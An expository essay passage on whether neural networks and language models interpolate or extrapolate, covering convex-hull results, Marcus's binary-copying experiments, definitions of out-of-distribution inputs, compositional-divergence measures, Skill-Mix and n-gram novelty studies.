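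Balestriero and colleagues then tested whether real images behave in the same way. They used MNIST, the handwritten digits described earlier, CIFAR, a set of small color photographs, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They checked whether each test image lay in the hull of the training images, first using very few numbers per image and then more. One method kept only a central patch of the picture, and another blurred and shrank the whole picture. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and it became negligible long before they reached the full image. The largest versions had 147 numbers, which is 19 percent of an MNIST picture and less than 1 percent of an ImageNet one.

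They could stop there because adding dimensions can't bring a point that is outside the hull back inside. If a whole picture is a weighted average of the training pictures, its central patch is the same weighted average of their central patches. So if the patch is outside the hull of the training patches, the whole picture must be outside the hull of the training pictures.

But a neural network's inner layers turn an image's pixels into an embedding, and new images might fall inside the hull in that embedding space. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, an image-recognition network that represents each picture with 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull. For comparison, they did the same with an untrained copy of the network and with random weighted sums of the pixels.

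| Embedding | Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sums of pixels | MNIST | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| Random sums of pixels | CIFAR | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| Random sums of pixels | ImageNet | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Untrained network | MNIST | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| Untrained network | CIFAR | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| Untrained network | ImageNet | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Trained network | MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
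| Trained network | CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Trained network | ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With ten numbers, most test images are inside. With 30, six of the nine figures are at or near zero, but the other three are between 14 and 22 percent. The 14 percent for MNIST has a margin of 12 points, so it depends heavily on which 30 numbers one picks. The paper's title says that learning in high dimension "always" amounts to extrapolation, but these three figures show that 30 dimensions are not always enough. Still, using all 512 numbers in the embedding can only reduce the share inside, and the trend leaves little doubt that it would be at or near zero.

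Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, reports that test images were also outside the hull when a trained network represented images with only 64 numbers. But Yousefzadeh describes the extent of the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", and a yes-or-no test cannot measure that extent.

None of these experiments used text. In the image experiments, the networks recognize the test images well, and those images come from the same source as the training images. If almost all of the test images are outside the hull, then being outside is normal and does not stop a network from giving the right answer.

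### Whether extrapolation is harder

The definition is a poor guide to difficulty, both for inputs inside the hull and for those outside it. Suppose the bottom-left pixel is black in every training picture of a digit, and someone slightly brightens that pixel in a training picture of a 7. Every weighted average of the training pictures is also black there, so the altered picture is outside the hull, even though it is still obviously a 7.

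A point far outside the hull can be easy to predict too. If a program can represent only straight lines through zero, and it learns from the single example that 1 goes with 1, it will correctly pair 1,000 with 1,000. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a neural network like this, with one input, one output and one adjustable connection. The network extends the rule "the output equals the input" to any number because it can't represent a rule that changes partway. It would fail for the same reason if the true relationship were a curve that looks straight only near the training examples.

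Points inside the hull can be hard. The function sin(πx) is 0 at every whole number and alternates between 1 and −1 at the midpoints between them. If a program is trained only on the whole numbers from 0 to 100, every output in its training data is 0. The input 50.5 is in the middle of the training range, but the correct output is 1, and the training data contains no evidence of this. The question about 4,817 rolls was a milder case of the same problem.

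In data with few dimensions, the hull may still be a useful warning sign. Barbiero and colleagues compared standard learning methods on 109 public data sets, with between 2 and 3,758 measurements per item, and concluded that it helps to know which test points lie outside the hull, because they think predictions there are usually less reliable. But they note that a program may do better on a point just outside the hull than on one inside it in a region with few training examples. They were also surprised to find only a weak relationship between the number of dimensions and how well the methods generalized. If leaving the hull were a serious problem in itself, the methods should have done much worse on data with many dimensions.

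### Text as the corners of a cube

For text, we can work out what the definition implies without an experiment. We have to turn words into numbers before we can take a weighted average of them, and the simplest way is one-hot encoding. This gives each token a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. To represent a question, we put its tokens' lists end to end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token question becomes a list of 1.5 million numbers, of which 30 are ones and the rest zeros.

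Any list of zeros and ones is a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Suppose a new question z is a weighted average of some training questions, and ignore any whose weight is zero. Wherever z has a 1, all the remaining training questions must also have a 1, because an average of zeros and ones is 1 only if it includes no zeros. For the same reason, they must all have a 0 wherever z has a 0. Each of them is therefore identical to z, so a question is inside the hull only if the training data contains exactly that question.

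In one-hot coding, then, "extrapolation" just means "not seen before". The question about the rolls becomes an extrapolation if someone misspells "bakery". This doesn't depend on high dimensions, because even in a square no corner is an average of the other three. Balestriero and colleagues use this property of cubes for a different purpose, to show that common methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions can mislead. Their data set was all the corners of a cube with 8 or more dimensions. Every corner is outside the hull of the rest, but the drawings place many of them between others.

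Bonnet and colleagues cite an earlier result about random corners of a d-dimensional cube. Once we pick more than about 1.21^d of them, their hull fills nearly all of the cube's volume. With 100 dimensions, that is about 240 million corners, a tiny fraction of the 10^30 that exist. Yet the hull contains no corners outside the sample, and only the corners matter for strings of symbols.

Language models first replace each token's one-hot list with an embedding, and later layers combine these embeddings into richer representations. In these representations, new text could in principle fall inside the hull, whereas with one-hot lists it is outside by definition. The results for images make that unlikely, since the embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But even if new text does fall outside the hull, we would need a reason to think this is more of an achievement for text than for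 a slightly altered picture of a 7.

### Marcus's even and odd numbers

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (1998) studied a more demanding kind of extrapolation. He trained small neural networks, with ten units between the inputs and outputs, to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned to copy them all. A network trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on the odd numbers. Given a string of ones, it copied every digit except the last, which it turned into a 0. Changing the number of units, the number of layers, the speed of learning or the order of the examples didn't help. When Marcus informally gave people a shorter version of the puzzle, they consistently copied the last digit as well.

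The reason lies in how such networks learn. After each example, the training program changes the connection from an input to the next unit by

change = learning rate × error signal × activity of the input

The last input was 0 for every even number, so the change was always 0 and the network never learned anything about that input. The last output was always supposed to be 0, so the network learned to keep it off. Each output has its own connections, which the program adjusts separately, so what the network learned about copying the other nine digits did not carry over to the tenth.

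Marcus also calls this a failure to extrapolate, but he draws the boundary in a different place. He counts an input as inside the "training space" if each of its digits has a value that appeared in that position during training, so a new even number is inside and every odd number is outside. Under the convex hull definition, both are outside, because both are unseen corners of a cube. Yet Marcus says in an interview in Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path* that such networks can copy new even numbers and fail on odd ones. The even numbers all lie in a flat space with nine dimensions, and the odd numbers lie outside it in a direction in which the training data never varied.

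The two definitions give opposite results for the question about the rolls. If the training data does not contain that exact question, it is outside the hull of the one-hot lists. But trillions of tokens of text will include every common word and digit in practically every position, so the question is inside Marcus's training space. Two people may therefore disagree about whether to call it an extrapolation or an interpolation, yet both may be right and may agree about everything the model does.

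In the same year, Jeffrey Elman replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that the failure on odd numbers is not troubling, because an input that never varies is like a feature an animal has never perceived. Kittens that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the brain cells that respond to them, and we do not expect people to see infrared light. Elman thought the important question was whether a network can use familiar words in new ways. He trained one on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was sometimes a subject but never an object. At first the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". After longer training it did, because "boy" had otherwise been used like "girl", "Sue" and other words for people.

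Marcus has a good answer to the comparison with perception. In another experiment, he trained a network to copy four-digit binary numbers and to invert them, changing each 1 to a 0 and each 0 to a 1. The network practiced inverting all 16 numbers, so it had plenty of experience with 1 as the last digit. But it practiced copying only even numbers, which end in 0, and it failed to copy 1111 because it had no experience of copying a final 1. Marcus adds that Elman's example required the network only to recognize which category "boy" belongs to, whereas copying requires a different output for each new input.

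In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus applies the same diagnosis to large language models, which he thinks do well close to their training data and break down far from it. The original experiment gives only limited support for this. It depends on an input direction, or a combination of input and task, that never varied in training, and such gaps are harder to find in training data that covers most of the web. Language models are also built differently. Marcus's networks could not complete "a blicket is a" after training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", but current models can usually repeat a pair of random tokens from earlier in a prompt. Their trouble with rare tokens suggests that a weaker version of the problem remains. The experiment is still a good example of novelty that matters, because the odd numbers, unlike a misspelled "bakery", required the network to extend a rule to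 a case it had no opportunity to learn from the training data.

### Distance instead of position

If being just outside the hull is unimportant, we could measure how far outside a point is. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes several ways to do this for optimization problems, such as searching for the best price using a model that predicts sales. The search tends to move into regions where the model has no data and its predictions are unrealistically good, so engineers restrict it to a region close to the training data. Some use the convex hull. Others consider the hull too strict, because of the result by Balestriero and colleagues, and include every point within a chosen distance ε of it. The slightly altered 7 would then be included, since it is only a tiny distance from the hull.

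Zhu and Burer propose treating the input and the predicted output together as one point, and requiring that point to lie in the hull of the training inputs and their outputs. In tests where they knew the true function, this usually led to smaller errors than the other methods. In the rolls example, the two training examples become the points (4,800, 12) and (4,850, 26), and their hull is the straight line between them. The correct answer gives the point (4,817, 29), which is well off the line, so the test would reject it. This shows that the answer is not a blend of the two known answers, even though the number of rolls is between the known numbers. But because the test can reject a correct answer, it is better for detecting that a model has done something other than blending than for deciding whether to trust the model.

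A simpler measure is the distance to the nearest training example. It handles the altered 7, and it also accounts for the fact that a point inside the hull may be far from any data. But it fails for functions whose output changes with every small change in the input. One example is deciding whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a string's closest neighbors always have the opposite answer. Marcus mentions this task as one that networks sometimes fail even inside the training space.

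The distance also depends on how we represent the items. Yousefzadeh found that two images could be close together as pixels but far apart in the features a network had learned, or the reverse. Distance is nearly useless for text in one-hot coding. Elman points out that any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so replacing "36" with "37" moves a question as far as replacing it with "banana". Adding "please" at the beginning shifts every other token by one position, which can put the question about as far from the original as an unrelated text. An embedding avoids these problems, but the choice of embedding determines which questions are close.

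### Interpolation along a curved surface

Chollet, who compares language models to continuous databases, thinks that deep learning does a different kind of interpolation, along the curved surface on which the data lie. The average of two pictures of handwritten digits usually looks like a double exposure. But if we moved gradually along the surface of all plausible digits, from one 7 to another, every picture on the way would be a 7.

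Suppose the circular wire has training points at 10 and 30 degrees. A new point at 20 degrees is outside their convex hull but halfway between them along the wire. With a thousand random training points, the average gap would be about a third of a degree, and every new point would have a close neighbor on each side. Balestriero and colleagues would still classify every new point as extrapolation, but Chollet would classify it as interpolation, so the argument from convex hulls does not refute his position.

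Chollet's version also has a difficulty, because it requires us to know the surface. This is easy for a circle, but for text we have only the representations that a model has learned, and a sufficiently clever representation can turn almost any problem into interpolation. Imagine winding the number line around a circle with a circumference of 36. The number 4,817 lands in the same place as 29, 65 and 101, so a model that represented numbers this way could find the remainder for boxes of 36 by looking at nearby numbers. But to place 4,817 on that circle, the model must already have worked out its remainder. If this counts as interpolation, then interpolating is compatible with computing the answer, and calling a model an interpolator is no longer a criticism.

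### Consequences for the novelty premise

The result about convex hulls disproves the idea that neural networks succeed because new inputs are weighted averages of old ones. It also disproves the rule of thumb that performance must collapse outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues draw both conclusions and call for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that would indicate something about performance. They do not claim that networks can handle inputs unlike anything in their training data, and their experiments did not test this.

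Approximate retrieval does not require an input to lie inside the hull. The lookup system that Khandelwal and colleagues built works the same way whether a new passage is inside the hull or outside it. It has to find similar stored text, and some of that text is nearly always more similar than the rest. A model could thus extrapolate, in the geometric sense, on every question it receives and still retrieve all of its answers.

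Being outside the hull is therefore far too weak a test for the novelty premise. A correct answer to an input outside the hull rules out a lookup table of the exact training questions, but so does a correct answer to any unseen question. The premise is that the inputs are not close to the training data, and an input can be outside the hull and still be close to that data. Marcus's odd numbers are closer to the kind of novelty the premise requires, because we can say precisely what the network had no chance to learn. To do the same for a language model, we would need to know which kinds of question its training data covers and how a new question differs from them.

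## What counts as outside the training distribution, and kinds of novelty

Researchers usually describe what training data covers in terms of probability and call an unfamiliar input "out of distribution". Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that people use the term ambiguously and so may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on unfamiliar data in general. At least three definitions are in use, and the same arithmetic question can be out of distribution under one but not another.

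### Three definitions of "in distribution"

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the strictest definition, which counts a problem as in distribution when the process that generates the test examples is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training examples. The MNIST test pictures meet this condition. The definition applies to a whole test or the procedure that produced it, so we can't judge a single question without knowing where it came from.

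A looser definition counts an input as inside the training distribution if it has non-zero probability. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, call an input out of support if the training distribution cannot produce it. They use "extrapolation" for predictions about such inputs, which differs from the sense based on convex hulls.

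Under the third definition, the training distribution must produce inputs of that kind often enough that a training set of realistic size will include some.

Suppose a program writes a million training questions about packing rolls in boxes of 36. To decide how many digits the number of rolls has, it flips a coin until it gets tails and uses one digit per flip. Half the numbers have one digit, a quarter have two, and so on. A 50-digit number has a probability of about one in 10^15, so the chance that the training set includes even one is about one in a billion.

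| Test question | Same source | Non-zero probability | Reasonably high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program happens to produce a 50-digit number | in | in | out |
| A teacher writes a test using only two-digit numbers | out | in | in |
| A teacher asks about 12.5 rolls | out | out | out |

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that when every input has non-zero probability, none is permanently outside training. But a learner may have to wait a very long time to see some of them. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show how the number of examples needed depends on the difference between training and test. Any rule that fits m training examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error of at most ε on the test if

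m ≥ (C · d / (ε · ρ)) · log(1 / (δ · ε · ρ))

Here C is a constant, d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is, and ρ is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events that make up at least a fraction ε of the test. If the test consists only of 50-digit numbers, ρ is at most one in 10^15, and the guarantee requires at least 10^15 times as many examples as it would if the training and test distributions were the same. A learner that happens to find the right method could need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

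"Reasonably high probability" has to refer to a kind of input, because almost any particular question of some length is extremely improbable. The LessWrong post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* illustrates this with a gambling house where everyone uses dice that land on six 58 percent of the time. In twelve rolls, the most likely sequence is twelve sixes, which is about 16,000 times as likely as any particular sequence with seven sixes. But there are about 2.5 million sequences with seven sixes, so a player rolls seven sixes 23 percent of the time and twelve sixes only about once in 700 attempts. Twelve sixes would therefore look suspicious even there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, think a similar effect explains why models of images sometimes assign higher probability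 to unfamiliar data than to their own training data. They propose checking whether an input is typical instead of whether it is probable. Doing this for a question in English requires someone to decide which features to count, a choice that is obvious for dice.

### Differences that do not matter

A test can be out of distribution under all three definitions and still be easy. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. In the test photographs that pixel is yellow, so none of them could have come from the training distribution, yet nobody expects the network to fail. The training data alone does not justify that expectation, because the rule "say what the animal is, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow" also fits every training photograph.

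They attribute the success to a preference for rules that depend on few features. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of n features and the learner considers only rules of that kind. The learner then needs (d + k log n)/ε examples, up to minor factors. The guarantee holds for any test in which the features used by the true rule and the learned rule have the same distribution as in training, however much the other features differ. Adding many irrelevant features only modestly increases the number of examples needed, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log n.

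The correct answer to the question about the rolls depends on the two numbers and not on the bakery, so the theorem covers a change from rolls to eggs. It does not cover new pairs of numbers, because it requires the relevant features to have the same joint distribution in training and test. It also does not show that language models prefer rules with few features. GPT-4's failure on the renamed Blocks World problems suggests that a model can depend heavily on words that are irrelevant to the correct rule.

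### Web text, several stages of training, and examples in the prompt

All three definitions assume that a training distribution exists, but a company that collects web pages, filters them and repeats the better ones has no process from which it could draw a second, independent sample. We can imagine such a process, but then the non-zero definition excludes almost nothing, because people could type nearly any string. The convex hull has the opposite problem, since nearly everything falls outside it. The high-probability definition is more useful, but it requires counting how often each kind of text occurs.

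*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a small artificial setting to avoid the problem. The researchers trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors. They could therefore be fairly sure that the typing errors they added to the test stories were new to the model. Few studies of large models have such control. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) found that a growing share of studies claimed to test generalization without checking how the test data related to the training data. The survey attributes this mainly to the size and secrecy of training collections.

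The survey also notes that the data can change between any two stages of training. A word problem can be rare in the web text but common in the synthetic exercises used later, as with SmolLM3 and GSM8K, so whether we call it in distribution depends on how much weight we give each stage. Reinforcement learning complicates this further because developers choose the problems but the model generates the attempts it learns from, so the distribution of that text changes as the model does.

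Prompts can also supply examples, as in "4 ★ 3 = 19; 5 ★ 2 = 27; 6 ★ 1 =". The answer is 37 if the star means squaring the first number and adding the second. Perhaps no training document uses the star this way, but puzzles that give a few examples and leave a blank are common. The final expression may therefore be unfamiliar, while the whole prompt is of a familiar kind and contains the evidence needed to work out the rule. Whether we call it out of distribution depends on how much of the prompt we treat as the input.

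Because of these difficulties, anyone who calls an input "out of distribution" should say whether the training distribution would never produce it or would produce it very rarely, and what kind of input they mean. Saying exactly what is new is often more helpful.

### Grades of novelty

Suppose a model's training data contains the original question about the rolls, many other remainder exercises solved by long division, and exercises about prices, but none that combine remainders with prices. The following questions are new in different ways.

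| What is new | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same text) | A bakery has 4,817 rolls and packs them in boxes of 36. How many rolls are left over? | 29 |
| Wording | If 4,817 buns go into trays that hold 36 each, how many will not fill a tray? | 29 |
| Values, in the same template | A bakery has 7,290 rolls and packs them in boxes of 48. How many rolls are left over? | 42 |
| Combination of known parts | A bakery packs 4,817 rolls in boxes of 36. It sells full boxes for $20 and leftover rolls for 75 cents. How much does it earn? | $2,681.75 |
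| Method | A bakery has 7^4,817 rolls and packs them in boxes of 36. How many rolls are left over? | 31 |

Finding the remainder when 7^4,817 is divided by 36 would take a very long time by long division, because 7^4,817 has 4,071 digits. But the remainders for 7, 7², 7³ and so on are 7, 13, 19, 25, 31 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 4,817 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 6, the answer is the fifth number in the cycle, 31. A model that had learned only long division would have to discover this shortcut.

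A further grade of novelty is a new concept, which is harder to put into a short question. One example is a number system in which 4,817 and 29 count as the same number because both leave a remainder of 29 when divided by 36. Carl Friedrich Gauss set out this idea systematically in 1801. Novelty at every grade is relative to the training data. The idea would have been new to most mathematicians a century before Gauss, but it is not new to a language model because many textbooks now cover it.

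A question can be new at one grade without being new at all the lower ones. The question about 7^4,817 rolls has the same template as the original and differs from it by only two characters, but it needs a new method. A Polish translation of the original shares almost no text with it but needs nothing new except knowledge of Polish. A program that searched for similar wording would flag the question about 7^4,817 rolls and miss the translation, even though the translation is easier.

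How novel an input is also depends on how we describe the problem. Netanyahu and colleagues separate out-of-combination inputs, whose parts each appear in training but not together, from other out-of-support inputs, and show how to turn the second kind into the first. Suppose the training numbers run from 4,000 to 5,000. The number 5,017 is outside that range, but it equals 4,990 plus 27. The training data can contain 4,990 and pairs of numbers that differ by 27, so only the combination is new. Rewriting an input this way helps a learner only if the true function has a suitable structure. They prove a guarantee for functions that multiply a representation of the known number by a representation of the difference.

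*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical definition that covers several grades. It calls a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if the wording differs but learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. This includes training items that pose a more general problem. An exercise that asks for a program to find the remainder of any division would be a duplicate of the question about 7,290 rolls, even though no training item contains those values. The definition is hard to apply because what is enough depends on the learner. One student might need a single exercise to learn to solve every remainder problem, while another needs fifty. Spiesberger and colleagues have a language model judge whether the training item states the same task, a task that includes it, or the insight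 needed to solve it.

### Measuring new combinations

For combinations of known parts, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, provide a numerical measure. They call the parts atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. A good test of combination should contain the same atoms as the training data, in similar proportions, but different compounds. To compare two frequency distributions P (training) and Q (test), they calculate

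C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

where p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in the training and test data. The sum is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

- atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5, calculated on the atoms
- compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1, calculated on the compounds

Their illustration uses two training questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and two test questions, "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Every verb, name and question pattern appears once in each pair, so the atom divergence is 0. The two pairs share no combination of question pattern and verb, so the compound divergence is 1 if we count only those combinations.

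Now suppose the training data is larger, and the two test combinations each make up 1 percent of it, while the other two make up 49 percent each. The test set is still split evenly between its two combinations, and the atoms are as well balanced as before. The compound sum becomes 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.68, so the compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.32. With both exponents set to 0.5, it would have fallen only to 0.86. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 as the exponent for training frequency because they think it matters more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often it does.

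They applied the measure to 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a program had built from explicit rules. The atoms were the rules, and the compounds groups of linked rules. A random split into training and test data had a compound divergence of 0. Splits designed to maximize compound divergence reached about 0.7, with an atom divergence of only 0.02. The three kinds of neural network they trained became much less accurate as compound divergence rose.

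*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) found the opposite relationship. One of its tests uses phrases such as "the cake on the plate", which appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Small transformers had done badly on this test. When Moisio and colleagues added other ways of building noun phrases to the training data, the models did better, even though compound divergence was higher. Compound divergence also rises when the training data contains combinations that the test lacks, and a model can learn from those extra combinations that a noun phrase works the same way wherever it occurs. So although compound divergence measures how much the combinations differ between training and test, it doesn't reliably measure how hard they are.

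Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, prefer several measures to one. They represent an arithmetic expression as a circuit, in which numbers feed into additions and multiplications. The circuit's size is the number of connections, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the answer. The bakery's earnings, 133 × 20 + 29 × 0.75, form a circuit of size 6 and depth 2. Using longer numbers changes neither measure, while adding a delivery charge raises the size to 8 and the depth to 3. Researchers can therefore distinguish a failure on longer numbers from a failure on longer calculations, which a single divergence score would combine.

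All these measures require knowledge of the parts from which the training data was built. Nobody has that for web text.

### Combinations too numerous to have occurred

Sometimes we can show, without searching the training data, that most combinations are new. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, listed 101 language skills that models should know from Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. They picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to illustrate all the skills in a few sentences about the topic. In one case, they asked for a text about dueling that used self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. In GPT-4's text, the speaker's victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

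In the hardest version they removed the 17 most common skills, leaving 84. There are about 3.1 billion ways to choose five of these and a topic, and 41 billion ways to choose six and a topic. The text collection they used for their estimates has up to 50 billion sentences, so these totals alone don't prove that most combinations are missing. The argument also needs the skills to be rare. If a skill appears in a fraction p_s of sentences, a topic appears in a fraction p_t, and there are L sentences, then the expected number of sentences containing a given combination is

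p_s^k · p_t · L

Yu and colleagues estimate that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10^10. With these values, at most about 7 percent of the combinations of five skills and 0.1 percent of those of six should occur in the collection. GPT-4 got full marks on 12 percent of the requests with five skills and 8 percent of those with six. Even if it succeeded on every combination that occurs in the collection, more than a third of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, would be on new combinations.

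The calculation assumes that skills occur independently. Yu and colleagues checked this for pairs but not for larger groups, which would have been too expensive. The assumption may well be false for real text, since a political speech is likely to contain several rhetorical tricks at once. If groups of five skills were twice as common as the formula predicts, the conclusion about five skills would fail. The conclusion about six skills is much safer, because groups of six would have to be about 80 times as common as predicted for it to fail. The results also depend on GPT-4 grading its own answers, with people checking only some of them.

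The expected number of occurrences also depends on the size of the collection. At an assumed 25 tokens per sentence, the 33 trillion tokens used to pretrain the larger DeepSeek-V4 model contain about 1.3 trillion sentences. The expected number then rises to about 1.8 for five skills, which is too high to rule out that the combination appeared in the training text, and to 0.026 for six. A newer model would have to do well with six or more skills for the same argument to apply.

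Skill-Mix is good evidence against the idea that models only copy passages. It is weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, because each skill is familiar and a model can sometimes illustrate several in turn without connecting them. Calculating the bakery's earnings, by contrast, requires connecting the steps, because the price calculation uses the result of the division.

### Creativity, and what is new to the developer

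The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three types, which *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) summarizes. Combinational creativity brings ideas from different domains into unfamiliar combinations, exploratory creativity searches for new solutions within an existing conceptual space, and transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space. Working out the bakery's earnings requires a modest combination, and Gauss's number system is a transformation. The cycle of remainders is harder to place because it is a new method for someone who knows only long division, but it follows from the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so it would count as exploratory.

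*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's types into mathematics tests but draws the boundaries differently. Its exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice with eight sides. Its transformative problems require a different strategy. For example, models practice going case by case to count the words that can be made from a few letters. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters, each used at most n − 1 times. It is easier to count all 3^n words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3^n − 3.

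When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models on such problems, the models improved notably on harder versions, only a little on problems that combined separately learned skills, and hardly at all on those that needed a different strategy. These results show how far training on a particular set of problems generalizes, but not how the models handle methods absent from all their training data, because counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique that Qwen's web text must have included.

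Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. A chess program may never have encountered a particular position, but if its programmer wrote rules for positions of that kind, its success reflects the programmer's knowledge. For the same reason, people are not supposed to practice for intelligence tests.

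Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. In local generalization, a system handles new examples of a known task, such as ones with new numbers of rolls. In broad generalization, it handles a wide category of tasks, including situations its developers could not foresee. In extreme generalization, it handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Large language models complicate Chollet's distinction because their developers have not read most of the training data. A puzzle can be new to every developer and still be in the model's training text. Chollet's definition requires the situation to be new to both the model and its developers, so such a puzzle would not meet it.

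### Bringing tasks into the distribution

Developers can also raise a model's scores by training it on more tasks like the ones people test. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that this happens almost inevitably with benchmarks, because a program can check their answers, as reinforcement learning requires. Teams therefore build practice environments, or sets of automatically scored tasks, that are close to the benchmarks in embedding space. Karpathy calls training on the test set "a new art form." Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe such environments as central to how the leading companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

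Some observers conclude that models now succeed largely because developers bring tasks into the training distribution. In their view, writing a web application or doing a familiar kind of research is in distribution because companies pay to train models on such tasks. The forum essay *AI in 2025* more cautiously describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture that includes real general improvement, hidden contamination and optimization for benchmarks.

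It makes little difference to someone who wants a web application how the model learned to write one. If developers could train models on every useful kind of task, the models might be extremely capable without going far beyond their training, but this would still differ from generalizing beyond the distribution. If a company must build a new training environment for each new kind of task, its model generalizes locally, in Chollet's terms. The people who choose which environments to add do much of the broad generalization, and they can't add practice for tasks that nobody has thought of.

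This account can also become impossible to refute if people call a task "in distribution" only after a model has succeeded at it, because the label then explains nothing. They would have to say in advance how similar a task must be to the practice tasks, and in what respect. Practice with remainders, for example, makes the template and the method familiar but leaves most pairs of large numbers unseen. Researchers can separately test whether the practice also helps with tasks for which nobody built an environment. Spiesberger and colleagues call it "shallow generalization" when training on some items of a benchmark improves scores on its other items but not on related benchmarks.

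## Searching the training data for wording, meaning and test questions

When the training data is public, a program can search it for the words of a question, for text with a similar meaning, or for other questions with the same solution.

### Runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not appear in the training data. Suppose the tokens are letters, the training data is "hello" and "world", and the new text is "lloyd". One of its five letters is new (y), as are two of its four pairs (oy and yd), two of its three triples (loy and oyd) and both of its runs of four (lloy and loyd). The share normally rises with n, because any run that contains a shorter new run is also new.

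People also reuse old phrases in new writing, so a model's n-novelty means little until we compare it with that of human text. McCoy and colleagues compared the two in 2021, in a study called RAVEN, using small models trained on up to 40 gigabytes of text. New token pairs were less common in the models' output (2 to 3 percent) than in human text (6 percent), but longer runs of tokens were new more often in the models' output.

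Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, and its training data, the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and email. For the human text, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete, because the Pile's own held-out portion overlapped with its training portion. A quarter of the held-out documents they sampled shared a run of 50 tokens with the training portion, and 2.4 percent shared a run of 1,000.

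Merrill and colleagues found the reverse of McCoy's results. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8 percent of token pairs were new, compared with 5 percent in the human text. But only 93 percent of the model's ten-token runs were new, compared with 98 percent in the human text. They suggest that larger models and larger collections may explain the difference from McCoy's results, and they found that the bigger Pythia models repeated more than the smaller ones. The method of choosing tokens mattered even more. When the model always took the most probable next token, only 69 percent of its ten-token runs were new. Many of the repeated passages were boilerplate, such as a software license that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

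### Why long runs are almost always new

Nearly all long runs of tokens in any fresh text are new. Merrill and colleagues estimate from the best models' results on the Pile that the uncertainty about the next token is about 1.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens. By a rough count, there are then about 2 × 10^16 possible 30-token runs, more than 50,000 times the number of tokens in the Pile. The Pile can't contain more 30-token runs than tokens, so a newly written run has less than one chance in 50,000 of appearing in it.

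More generally, if no token ever has a probability above q, and the collection C has |C| tokens, then

expected share of new n-grams ≥ 1 − |C| · qⁿ

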